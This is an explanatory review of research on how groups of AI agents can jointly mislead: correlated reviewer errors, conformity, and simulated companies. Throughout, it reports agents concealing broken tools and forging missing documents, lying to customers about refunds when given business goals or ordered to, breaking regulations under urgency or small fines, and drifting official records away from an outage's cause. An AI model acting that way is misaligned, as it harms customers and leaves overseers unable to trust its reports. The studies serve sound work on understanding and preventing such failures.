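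Part of the likeness comes from preference training, in which a model learns to favour answers that a reward signal scores more highly. Begin and colleagues compared the model Tulu 3 before and after this step. The copies' mistakes became more alike, with the error correlation rising from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. Developers use preference training to teach good conduct as well as correct answers, so it may support both the hopeful prediction about ten honest reviewers and the gloomy one.

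An operator can reduce the correlation somewhat without changing the model. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. All these figures come from models far smaller than the best current ones. Questions about popular misconceptions may also exaggerate how often models fail together, since all of them learned from text that contains those misconceptions.

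Using a different model doesn't make errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but will share more of those they make.

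Kim and colleagues also had models mark one another's answers. Each marker gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. A copy that reviews a statement written by another copy may miss errors for the same reason.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to checking a web page against a file. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. Together, the nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. *Agreement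 Overstates Evidence*, a 2026 comparison of ten open-weight judges, found a milder version of the problem, with the ten providing about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

People do not make independent errors either. On the same measure, Kohli puts human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges across three sets of sentences, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This is one of the few direct comparisons with people, but it probably overstates the human advantage. The majority of annotators defined the right answer, so if most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading was counted as correct.

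### Ten reviewers and one false statement

The effective number works for averages and majority votes. In a review, one objection may be enough to stop a false page, so the company needs to know how often every reviewer misses it. If ten reviewers work independently and each catches a false statement 30% of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

A beta-binomial model can account for the correlation between copies. It assumes that false statements differ in difficulty, so each has its own probability of being missed by a copy. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. For a given statement, each copy succeeds or fails independently. The average miss rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation between copies is 1 / (a + b + 1). To get an average miss rate of 70% and a correlation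 of 0.68, a must be about 0.33 and b about 0.14. With values this low, most statements are either missed by nearly every copy or caught by nearly every copy.

The chance that all ten copies miss is the product of ten fractions, (a + k) / (a + b + k), with k running from 0 to 9. The first fraction, 0.70, is the chance that the first copy misses. If it does, the statement is probably hard, so the second copy misses it 90% of the time. The third copy misses 94% of the time if the first two did, and the tenth misses over 98% of the time if the previous nine did. Multiplying all ten fractions gives about 50%.

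| Each reviewer catches | One reviewer misses | All ten miss, independent | All ten miss, correlation 0.40 | All ten miss, correlation 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.25% | 1.6% |

Adding nine copies to one weak reviewer reduces the chance of a miss only from 70% to 50%. If each copy catches 95% of false statements, ten copies together miss about 1.6%, roughly a third of what one copy would miss. Extra copies help, but most of the protection comes from the quality of the individual copy. A single good reviewer misses 5%, close to the 3% that ten independent weak reviewers would miss.

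A beta distribution is a convenient assumption that could be badly wrong, but it can be checked against Kohli's nine judges. Given their average error rate of 32% and average correlation of 0.39, the beta-binomial model predicts that all nine will be wrong on about 4.7% of the sentence pairs and all nine right on about 29%. The actual figures were 5.1% and 29%. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair in a thousand. The beta distribution therefore seems reasonable, at least for different models judging sentences.

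The correlation of 0.68 is harder to defend. It comes from a forecasting study in which small models answered general-knowledge questions separately, and copies may miss the same false safety claims more or less often than this figure implies. The calculation also assumes that every reviewer has the thermostat test report in its context. If only some have it, their verdicts may differ much more than the correlation suggests.

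In one respect the calculation overstates how reliable copies are, because it treats the false statement as if it came from outside. In an AI organisation, another copy of the same model will often have written it. If writing a false claim is the same kind of failure as overlooking one, then one copy has already missed the error before the review starts, and the statement is more likely to be one that copies find hard to catch. Under this assumption, the beta-binomial model gives a 71% chance that all ten weak reviewers miss it, and a 31% chance even when each copy catches 95% of false statements in general. The assumption is strong, since a copy asked to look for errors may notice what it overlooked while writing. Still, a 95% catch rate that a developer measures on varied test statements may be a poor guide to how well copies catch the mistakes their own model tends to make.

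### Choosing alike and choosing differently

A manager might try to solve this by telling each reviewer to look at something the others are unlikely to check. Human colleagues can do this fairly well without discussing it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can too. They asked 301 people and 16 models to answer twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a disease. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. People played with other people, and each model played with a separate copy of itself, with no way to communicate.

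| Task | Two people give the same answer | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models understood the task. Their written reasoning in the third group was mostly about finding obscure answers, but two copies often thought of the same one. The results varied a lot between models. When told to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer only 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Telling models that their partner was an exact copy made little difference on average, though it helped the models that do not reason at length before answering.

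Models did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list a hundred valid answers and then pick one at random, and two copies then agreed 12% of the time. An operator could use the same idea in review by having a program assign each copy a different section or set of records, so the copies do not have to guess what the others are doing.

Investigators often question people separately, because those who are covering something up may contradict one another unless they have agreed on a story. Copies of one model, being good at matching answers, might give the same false account without exchanging a message, because they all arrive at the same answer first. This is speculation, since naming a city is very different from inventing an excuse. But the possibility means that an auditor should treat matching answers from two copies as weaker evidence than matching answers from two employees.

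### When copies can see one another's answers

In an office, the last person to approve a document can usually see who has already signed it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how this kind of information affects copies of a model. They gave each copy in a group of 50 one of two opposing opinions. At each step they picked one copy at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked which opinion it supported. The copies had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most political or social but some as trivial as cats against dogs.

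One formula fitted nearly all the results. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports option B to 1 if everyone supports option A. The chance that a copy chooses A is ½ × [tanh(β × (m + h)) + 1], where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. For illustration, suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. A copy then chooses A about 60% of the time when opinion is evenly divided, but less than 3% of the time when all the others support B.

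When β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, a group can therefore stay on the side its members would not have chosen. Copies of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 45 of the 50 started with the second, virtually every group ended up there. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model's leaning was strong enough to bring the group to its preferred side from any starting point. Groups of Gemma copies could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for the version of Gemini tested and 30% for the version of ChatGPT.

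De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it is stuck on a choice that goes against its own leaning. The copies were not deceiving anyone, and most of the questions had no correct answer. The models also had to reply at once, with little or no reasoning. Even so, the result suggests that each reviewer should give its verdict before it sees the others'. A copy that would object to the safety page on its own might approve it after seeing nine approvals.

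The number of agents can matter too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) paired copies of one model at random and had each choose one of two words. Both gained points if their words matched and lost points if they did not. Each copy remembered only its last five encounters and knew nothing about the wider group. Over many rounds, the groups nearly always settled on a single word.

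Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one that individual copies had preferred at the start. Interaction strengthened an existing preference in some groups, created a new one in others, and reversed one in others. Single copies of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to favour "gay". As groups grew, the result became more predictable until the same word won every time. This happened with as few as two agents for one combination of model and words, but only at around 10,000 for another. To reach such sizes, the researchers ran simulations using the models' recorded choice probabilities, after checking that these matched the models' actual behaviour.

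A developer that tests one copy, or even five, could therefore miss what a larger group would do. Quadir, announcing the study's journal publication for City St George's, University of London, relays the authors' caution that by "bias" they mean a mismatch between individual and group preferences within the game, not a departure from human values. Flint and his co-authors expect deception to depend on group size too, but they did not test this. Neither their experiment nor the one on conformity included people, so it is unclear whether copies conform to the group more than office staff do.

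### Whether a different model finds more

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on review. The test material was 30 pieces of work, split equally between code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 pieces. Copies of that model reviewed the work in fresh sessions, without seeing the conversation that produced it. Three models from other developers also reviewed it.

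Two reviews by fresh copies of the original model together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by a fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair may have done better because different models have different blind spots, or because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. It did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the result is consistent with either explanation. A small, cheap model from another developer did no better than a copy of the original.

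Two copies of the same model often found different errors as reviewers. Of the errors that at least one copy found, both found about 52%, compared with 37 to 46% for pairs of different models. A second copy was therefore useful, though less so than a good different model. Starting a fresh session hardly helped by itself. On a combined score for finding real errors and avoiding false alarms, fresh copies got 28.6% and copies reviewing within the original conversation got 27.1%, a difference that was not significant. The study is a preprint by a single author, and its records of the same-model reviews are incomplete. Song discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them.

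An operator who wants a second model could choose one by how differently it behaves, since the company name is a poor guide. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by running their answers to open-ended prompts through a compression program. If two models write in similar patterns, a file containing both their answers compresses further. Pairs that were less similar by this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated tests. The correlation was modest, at about −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten tests. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

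These results suggest that the heater company would do better with one capable reviewer who has access to the test reports than with ten copies that see only the summary. If the company can afford a second reviewer, a strong model from another developer is better than another copy, and the two should work separately. Human reviewers share errors too, but the little evidence comparing them with models suggests that they share fewer, so replacing a varied staff with copies of one model probably leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake.

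None of these experiments measured deception directly. They tested general knowledge, word games, opinions and planted mistakes, and no agent had a reason to let a falsehood through. Song's reviewers came closest to the heater company's situation, but they were looking for faults in a document, whereas the fault in the safety page can be found only by comparing it with a report in another department. The evidence is therefore much stronger for shared blind spots than for shared honesty. Error correlations do not show what makes an agent object or keep quiet, so they cannot be used to predict whether ten copies would all speak up about a falsehood they had recognised.

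## Experiments on motive: agents without fear or personal gain

Self-interest can affect whether a person who spots a false statement objects to it. If the heater company's test engineer objects to the safety page, she delays the launch, annoys her manager and may have to explain why her own summary was so mild. If she keeps quiet, she will probably hear no more about it. An AI agent in her place lacks these reasons to hide an error, and it has less reason to avoid opening a test report that might contain bad news.

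But self-interest also makes people refuse orders. An engineer whose manager tells her to certify a dangerous heater may refuse because she could go to prison if someone is hurt, or because she does not want to think of herself as a liar. An agent cannot be imprisoned and may have nothing like shame, so it might carry out an order that an employee would refuse out of fear or shame.

Most experiments on this subject test ordinary lying or rule-breaking, because the agent has the relevant facts when it says something false. They are still relevant to diffused deception, because facts stay divided across an organisation when whoever has them hides a failure, leaves out a doubt or lets a colleague's mistake pass.

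### Sanctions with nothing to bite on

The law has long had rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, such as employees and trustees. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how well those rules would work for AI. People who misbehave in these roles risk dismissal, fines, prison and a damaged reputation, which deter them because they value their money, freedom and good name. Kolt argues that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them, and damage to reputation raises the same difficulty. Even dismissal may be impractical if a lot depends on the agent or if it can resist being shut down.

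Developers could try to build self-interest into agents so that sanctions would work on them, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a reason to put itself before the person it works for, which is the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to control. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. In cases of diffused deception, an agent with a record to protect would also have the engineer's reasons for keeping quiet.

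Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents cause harm when they are disloyal, whereas AI agents often cause it because they are not capable enough, as when a customer-service agent misstates company policy in a situation it has not encountered before. Humans and AI agents differ less in this respect when deception is diffused, because the people involved are not disloyal either, and fines for lying do not deter people who believe what they write.

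Being unable to threaten AI agents with punishment may therefore matter less than one would expect, especially as Vaughan found little evidence that such threats restrain human managers. Developers can also retrain a model, which changes the behaviour of every copy at once, whereas dismissing one employee leaves the others with their habits. A regulator can still fine the company that runs the agents.

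Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether the threat of such a fine changes what agents do. They set up each of twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system and asked it to choose among five toner cartridge suppliers. They instructed it to watch costs and delivery times, and also mentioned a state environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000. Only two suppliers had the environmental certificate. The cheaper of these two charged $5,200, while the cheapest supplier without a certificate charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

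When the instructions said that the regulation required a certified supplier and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. The certified supplier cost $2,400 more, the same amount as the fine, so breaking the rule was cheaper with an audit unlikely. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%.

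Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. The parents treated the fine as a price that entitled them to be late.

The agents had nothing to lose because the company would have paid the fine, but the amount still changed what several of them did. Fining a company can evidently influence its agents through their goal of saving it money, as long as the fine is in their context and large enough. Adding to the instructions that another company had been fined also raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% when the fine was small and the rule was worded more softly. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little. These results don't contradict Kolt, whose argument is about punishing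 the agent itself. They do mean that a regulator who wants to influence AI agents should avoid small, rarely enforced fines, which for some models are worse than none.

### Carrying out a dishonest order

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people and models directly in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They used a standard test of honesty in which someone watches a die roll in private, reports the number and earns one cent for each point reported. Reporting a six every time earns the most, and nobody can prove that a particular report is false.

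In one study, people either reported ten die rolls themselves or had a machine report them. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who told the machine which number to report for each roll. Others set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% of them chose full accuracy. Similarly, managers who give an AI agent a sales target can get a dishonest result without asking for one, and perhaps without quite admitting to themselves that they want it.

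Köbis and colleagues tested whether people and AI models would cheat when asked to. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned money for following the instructions. About half of those whose instructions called for full cheating refused and reported honestly. Llama 3.3 complied with such instructions 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. The models complied just as readily with instructions written for people. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a person who cheats on someone's behalf bears a moral burden that the pay may not make up for, whereas a machine bears no such burden.

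The researchers also tested warnings. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. But a company would have to write such a ban for every task, and the ban did not stop every model. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to dissuade.

These results suggest that lacking a personal stake makes agents far more obedient than people, but all four models date from 2023 and 2024. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports on 18 models, most of them newer, acting as customer-service agents in matters such as refunds, security deposits and health-insurance claims. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, contains 64 cases in which a written rule favours the customer and the company would profit from denying it, along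 with 48 in which the company is right to refuse.

A false answer from such an agent might be a lie, or it might come from not knowing the rule. To tell these apart, the researchers first showed the model the rule and the customer's record and asked a neutral question, such as whether this customer was entitled to a refund. They counted lies only when the model had answered this question correctly. In one version, the agent's instructions then gave it a business goal that favoured the company and didn't mention lying. In another, the instructions told it to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. On average, the models lied in about a quarter of cases with only the business goal and in about 69% when told to lie.

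The averages conceal very large differences between models. These are some of the results with customers who started out distrustful:

| Model | Lied with only a business goal | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

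GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have no more to lose than the other models, yet they almost never lied, even when directly ordered to. So an agent can refuse to lie without being afraid, and training can evidently fill part of the role that conscience has in people. The same study found that further training for honesty made a model lie less often when it was given a business goal. Training that rewarded the company's preferred outcome did not clearly make it lie more, though the researchers tried this only on a small scale.

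These results don't show that models in general have become more honest since the die-roll study, because denying someone a refund is a different task and Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro are also recent models. The knowledge check shows that the model could work out what the customer was owed when asked directly, but not that the agent was considering this while it argued with the customer. In some of the "lies", the business goal may have kept the agent from considering the rule at all. The customer would still lose the refund, but these cases would be a little more like diffused deception within a single agent.

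Instructions that are not themselves dishonest can still lead agents to act dishonestly. In the purchasing experiment, a manager's blanket permission to use any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and level of fine. A deadline had an even larger effect. With the softer wording of the regulation and the small fine, all twelve models complied 9% of the time or less once the employee said the purchase was urgent. Okamoto and colleagues call urgency the one weakness that every model shares, which slightly overstates the result, since Grok complied only 8% of the time in this condition even without a deadline. But GPT-OSS-120B, one of the most compliant models, complied only 9% of the time under urgency, compared with 67% when the employee said outright that he was overriding the rule.

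Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked restored full compliance under urgency only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. MiniMax, DeepSeek and Gemma stayed at zero compliance. An agent does not suffer when a delivery is late, so worry about the consequences for itself can't explain why a deadline is so effective. Human buyers also cut corners when they are in a hurry, and nobody gave them the same task, so the experiment does not show that agents are worse than people.

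The purchasing agents were much more open about their conduct than the General Motors staff who took no notes at safety meetings. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 choices that broke the rule, and in 96% of them the agent mentioned the regulation in its answer. Often it said that it was recommending an uncertified supplier anyway. When the employee replied only "can you double-check that?", agents that had broken the rule frequently corrected themselves, though the worst-performing model tended to do the reverse. A colleague or an auditor has a chance to catch an agent that breaks rules openly, but only if the colleague reads the answer and any summary passed to the next person still mentions the rule. The two models most likely to leave out the rule, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5, were among the most compliant overall, so a company cannot assume that a compliant model will also be open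 about its lapses.

### Unwelcome facts and hidden failures

People sometimes avoid finding out whom their choices harm. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with a game in which one person chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. When people knew what each option would give the other person, many chose the fair one. In another version, they could find this out for free or stay ignorant. People chose ignorance and made fewer fair choices. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the study also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment that controlled for alternative explanations.

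Sharing a decision has a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a third person, or $5 for each. Most people deciding alone chose the equal division. When two people decided, and the third person got the bad outcome only if both chose selfishly, each was much more likely to choose selfishly. No one could then single out either of them for blame. At the heater company, the engineer, the writer and the director each contribute only part of the false claim, so each can feel that the others made the decision. Company culture may add to this, since people can keep up a biased belief much more easily when everyone around them shares it, according to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*.

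An AI agent gains no money by staying ignorant, so it should not have this reason to leave a test report unopened. Researchers could easily test this by letting an agent choose whether to read the report before it writes the safety page. The experiments on dishonest orders and fines did not offer that choice, because they either gave the agent the relevant facts or showed that it could work them out. The people who run agents still have many ways to stay wilfully ignorant, such as using the dial in the die-roll study or never asking how an agent met its target.

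The evidence on hidden errors is more direct and goes against the hopeful view. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 11 models 200 ordinary tasks that they could not complete as asked, for example because a file-reading tool was broken or the document the user wanted did not exist. The researchers counted an agent as deceptive if its final report made the task look successful when the record of its actions showed that it had failed. An agent that guessed or made up material counted as honest if it gave any sign of doing so.

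When the file-reading tool was broken, agents answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In other tasks, where the file the user had named was unreadable but one with a similar name was available, agents used the substitute without saying so in 54% of cases. When the user asked them to download and analyse a document that did not exist, they forged it 45% of the time. They saved the forgeries, some of which were medical records, under the requested names and drew their conclusions from them.

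Nobody had threatened these agents or offered them anything for success. Guo and colleagues think the cause is how developers train models and build tools. Training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, often more strongly than it rewards sticking to what the model can verify. An error message such as "file not found" is just another line of text and contains no instruction about what to do next, so the agent may carry on as if the step had worked. Neither cause requires an intent to deceive. GPT-5 never forged the nonexistent document. Guo and colleagues say this is probably because OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception. But it still failed to mention the broken file reader in 62.5% of cases, exactly the average.

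In an AI organisation, a hidden failure like this can easily become diffused deception. Suppose the heater company asks one agent to summarise a year of thermostat tests and another to write the safety page. The summarising agent cannot open the data, so it makes up plausible figures and reports success. The writing agent relies on the summary in good faith and tells customers that the heater passed its tests. Only the summarising agent had any sign that something was wrong, and it never saw the page. The General Motors engineer's false answer about the switch similarly misled his colleagues.

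Clearer instructions reduced the deception but did not eliminate it. When the researchers told three of the most deceptive agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, deceptive answers fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5 and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. The answer format also mattered. Many tasks required the agent to reply only by picking an option or filling in a fixed template, which left no obvious place to say that a file would not open. Dropping this requirement reduced unreported failures by between 22 and 40 percentage points. Companies like fixed formats because other software can read them, so agents whose output goes straight to other agents are the most likely to face this pressure. Guo and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, and human subordinates also hide failures from their superiors. But the study shows that agents can still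 fail to report problems when they have no fear or ambition.

### What takes the place of self-interest

The goal in an agent's instructions explains much of this conduct. The purchasing assistant was told to watch costs, so a small fine looked cheap. Several of the customer-service agents lied when their instructions favoured the company. Employees weigh their employer's goals against their own interests and scruples, whereas an agent can weigh its instructions only against what it learned in training. An assigned role, such as buyer or customer-service agent, probably matters too, but each experiment gave the agent a role and a goal together, so the role's separate contribution is unknown.

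Patterns learned from human writing may also contribute. People have written a great deal about employees who cut corners to please a manager, and a model trained on it may continue in the same way when its context describes a similar office. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) looked for such parallels in *Workerville*. They gave six models 210 office tasks under 16 working conditions, varying how the supervisor behaved, what colleagues said and what the agent's stored memories contained. They recorded whether the agent disclosed confidential information, did something destructive or did its work badly. When all conditions were neutral, 26.7% of runs contained at least one of these.

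Researchers who study human employees treat misconduct for the good of the organisation as a distinct type. An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that an AI agent with no stake in the company may also do wrong on its behalf if others describe the wrong as good teamwork. Under a supportive supervisor, adding harmful colleagues, who presented risky shortcuts as efficient or cooperative, raised the rate of misconduct by 38.9 percentage points. Replacing protective colleagues with harmful ones under a neutral supervisor raised it by almost the same amount, 39.8 points. But the experiment cannot show that the description caused the increase, because the harmful colleagues also directly encouraged the agent to bypass approvals and disclose information, and there was no condition in which they did so without calling it efficient.

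One could object that these findings undermine the idea of an agent with nothing to gain, and that it may be pointless to insist that models have no interests if they act in every way as though they did. The models cover up failures as an embarrassed employee might, and weigh fines as a calculating manager would. In Workerville, they also behaved 33.5 points worse when their memories were full of resentment than when their memories encouraged caution.

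Luo and colleagues reply that similar behaviour can come from different causes. An employee who feels badly treated may retaliate, whereas an agent, on their account, produces its next action from the instructions, messages and memories in front of it, without any sense of injustice. One of their results supports this. Giving an agent with resentful memories a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues worsened its conduct by 14.5 points. A resentful employee should calm down in a more supportive workplace, so theories of human resentment cannot explain the result. However, the result does not prove that agents have no interests of any kind, and Luo and colleagues assume rather than show that agents feel nothing.

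KnownLieBench also provides weak evidence that the agents had no fear of exposure. They lied about equally often to suspicious and trusting customers, even though suspicious customers caught far more of the lies. A person who was afraid of getting caught would presumably lie less to a suspicious customer. The evidence is weak because the agents could only infer a customer's suspicion from what he said.

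The remedy depends on the cause. If the summarising agent at the heater company hid its failure out of something like fear, its operator should make honest reports safe, as good managers do. If the cause was a template with no space for bad news, the operator should change the template. The results on instructions and answer formats fit the second explanation well, although a nervous employee might also become more honest if his form had a box for problems. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would have to keep the task, goal and format the same and vary only what happens to the agent after it admits a failure, such as whether the operator keeps or replaces it.

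## Simulated companies: divided work and shared memory

An agent that hides a failure gives its colleagues false information, but the heater company's safety page was false even though nobody there had hidden anything. Researchers test whether honest AI agents can fail in the same way by having several agents run a simulated company, with the facts divided among them. They then compare what the company records or publishes with what happened in the simulation.

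### An outage at Helios Field Services

The simulation most like the heater case is an informal one, described in Rohit Krishnan's essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* in his newsletter, Strange Loop Canon. Krishnan wanted to know whether agents that are truthful individually could still mislead as a group. He set up a service company called Helios Field Services in Vei, a program that simulates a business with its email, chat, repair tickets, work orders and billing records. Five agents ran the company and were responsible for operations, finance, customers, engineering, and risk and compliance. Each could see and change different parts of the system.

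One of Helios's main customers, Clearwater Medical, had an outage. A clock in the billing system timed it against the service-level agreement, the part of a contract that promises a certain standard of service. Once the outage had lasted long enough, Helios should have opened a review and a credit for the customer. Over several rounds, the agents received pieces of information about the cause, which involved a decision to put an approval on hold.

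The finance agent wrote a line about "release timing" that did not mention the hold. The engineering agent read it and described the sequence of release steps, also without mentioning the hold. The operations agent read the engineering line, changed the work order to "monitoring" and added a note about a handoff. By the sixth round, the company's records were consistent but did not mention the cause, and they would have misled an auditor who looked up the case. The billing system showed the clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough that Helios owed Clearwater a review and a credit.

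Each agent described the problem in the terms of its own job, as the heater engineer did when she wrote "some wear, under review". The next agent worked from that description and never saw what it left out. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied several arrangements, including chains in which each agent sees only the previous agent's output. They report that group failures were frequent and that safeguards on individual agents could not prevent them.

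In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened. None of them changed its account, and they wrote five more reports along the same lines. Until then, the case fits the definition of diffused deception. Afterwards, the agent responsible for the clock had the truth in its context, so it is hard to say that no member knew. Krishnan adds that the agents' changes to the official record contradicted their own written reasons, which he would call misconduct in a human manager. However, nothing in his account suggests that they wanted to deprive the customer of the credit.

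Krishnan then ran a single agent through the same scenario with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix chance events in a simulation, and it did not drift from the truth. Pressure from the company's leadership made no apparent difference to the group. He concludes that the agents were well behaved individually and that the failure came from how they worked together. But the single agent had no narrow role, no colleague's summary to rely on, and all the evidence in one place, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

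The essay names no models and gives no number of runs, and Krishnan adjusted the scenario until the failure appeared, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. In the versions he discarded, the agents were careful not to lie about the cause when the scenario looked like a test of whether they would. They also stayed close to the truth when they saw the raw evidence early, when their instructions told them to revise outdated explanations, or when their goals mentioned integrity. In several attempts, he gave all the roles a shared document, and the drift disappeared as the company behaved like a group of people editing one note.

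A company could adopt any of these measures cheaply, but Krishnan found them by trial and error and did not measure how much each contributed. The shared document is the most interesting for diffused deception because it directly addresses the separation of facts.

### Facts that agents do not think to mention

The hidden profile is psychologists' standard test of how groups handle facts that are split among their members. Everyone receives the same set of facts, which favours a wrong choice, and each member also receives a private fact. The private facts together point to the right choice. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of these tests, which found that human groups talked much more about the facts they all had than about those only one member knew. They also reached the right answer less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

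Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, created 65 tasks of this kind for AI agents. In one, four agents choose between three refuges. They all know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. North Hill is the right choice, but an agent needs the others' facts to see why.

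Across 15 models, groups of agents averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents that had all the facts from the start were right 80.7% of the time. The best model in groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. None of the agents had a reason to hide anything. They did not know that their colleagues had different information, and often agreed on the obvious choice before anyone had mentioned the facts against it.

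More discussion did not solve the problem. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23% of the time after 15 rounds and 13% after 20. Discussion also helped larger groups less. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks differed between group sizes. This is discouraging for companies that add agents to bring in more specialised knowledge.

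Li, Naito and Shirado also gave three of the tasks to people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 groups | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the performance gap between divided and complete information for people, but less than a third of it for GPT-4.1. The evidence is thin, covering three tasks and one older model, but the agents were worse than people at bringing facts into the conversation and better at using them when they had them all. If this holds more widely, an AI organisation would gain more than a human one from a system that shares facts automatically.

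The researchers tried several remedies on 18 of the tasks:

| How the agents shared information | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gave one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading choice | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message automatically included everything it knew | 92.6% | 98.2% |

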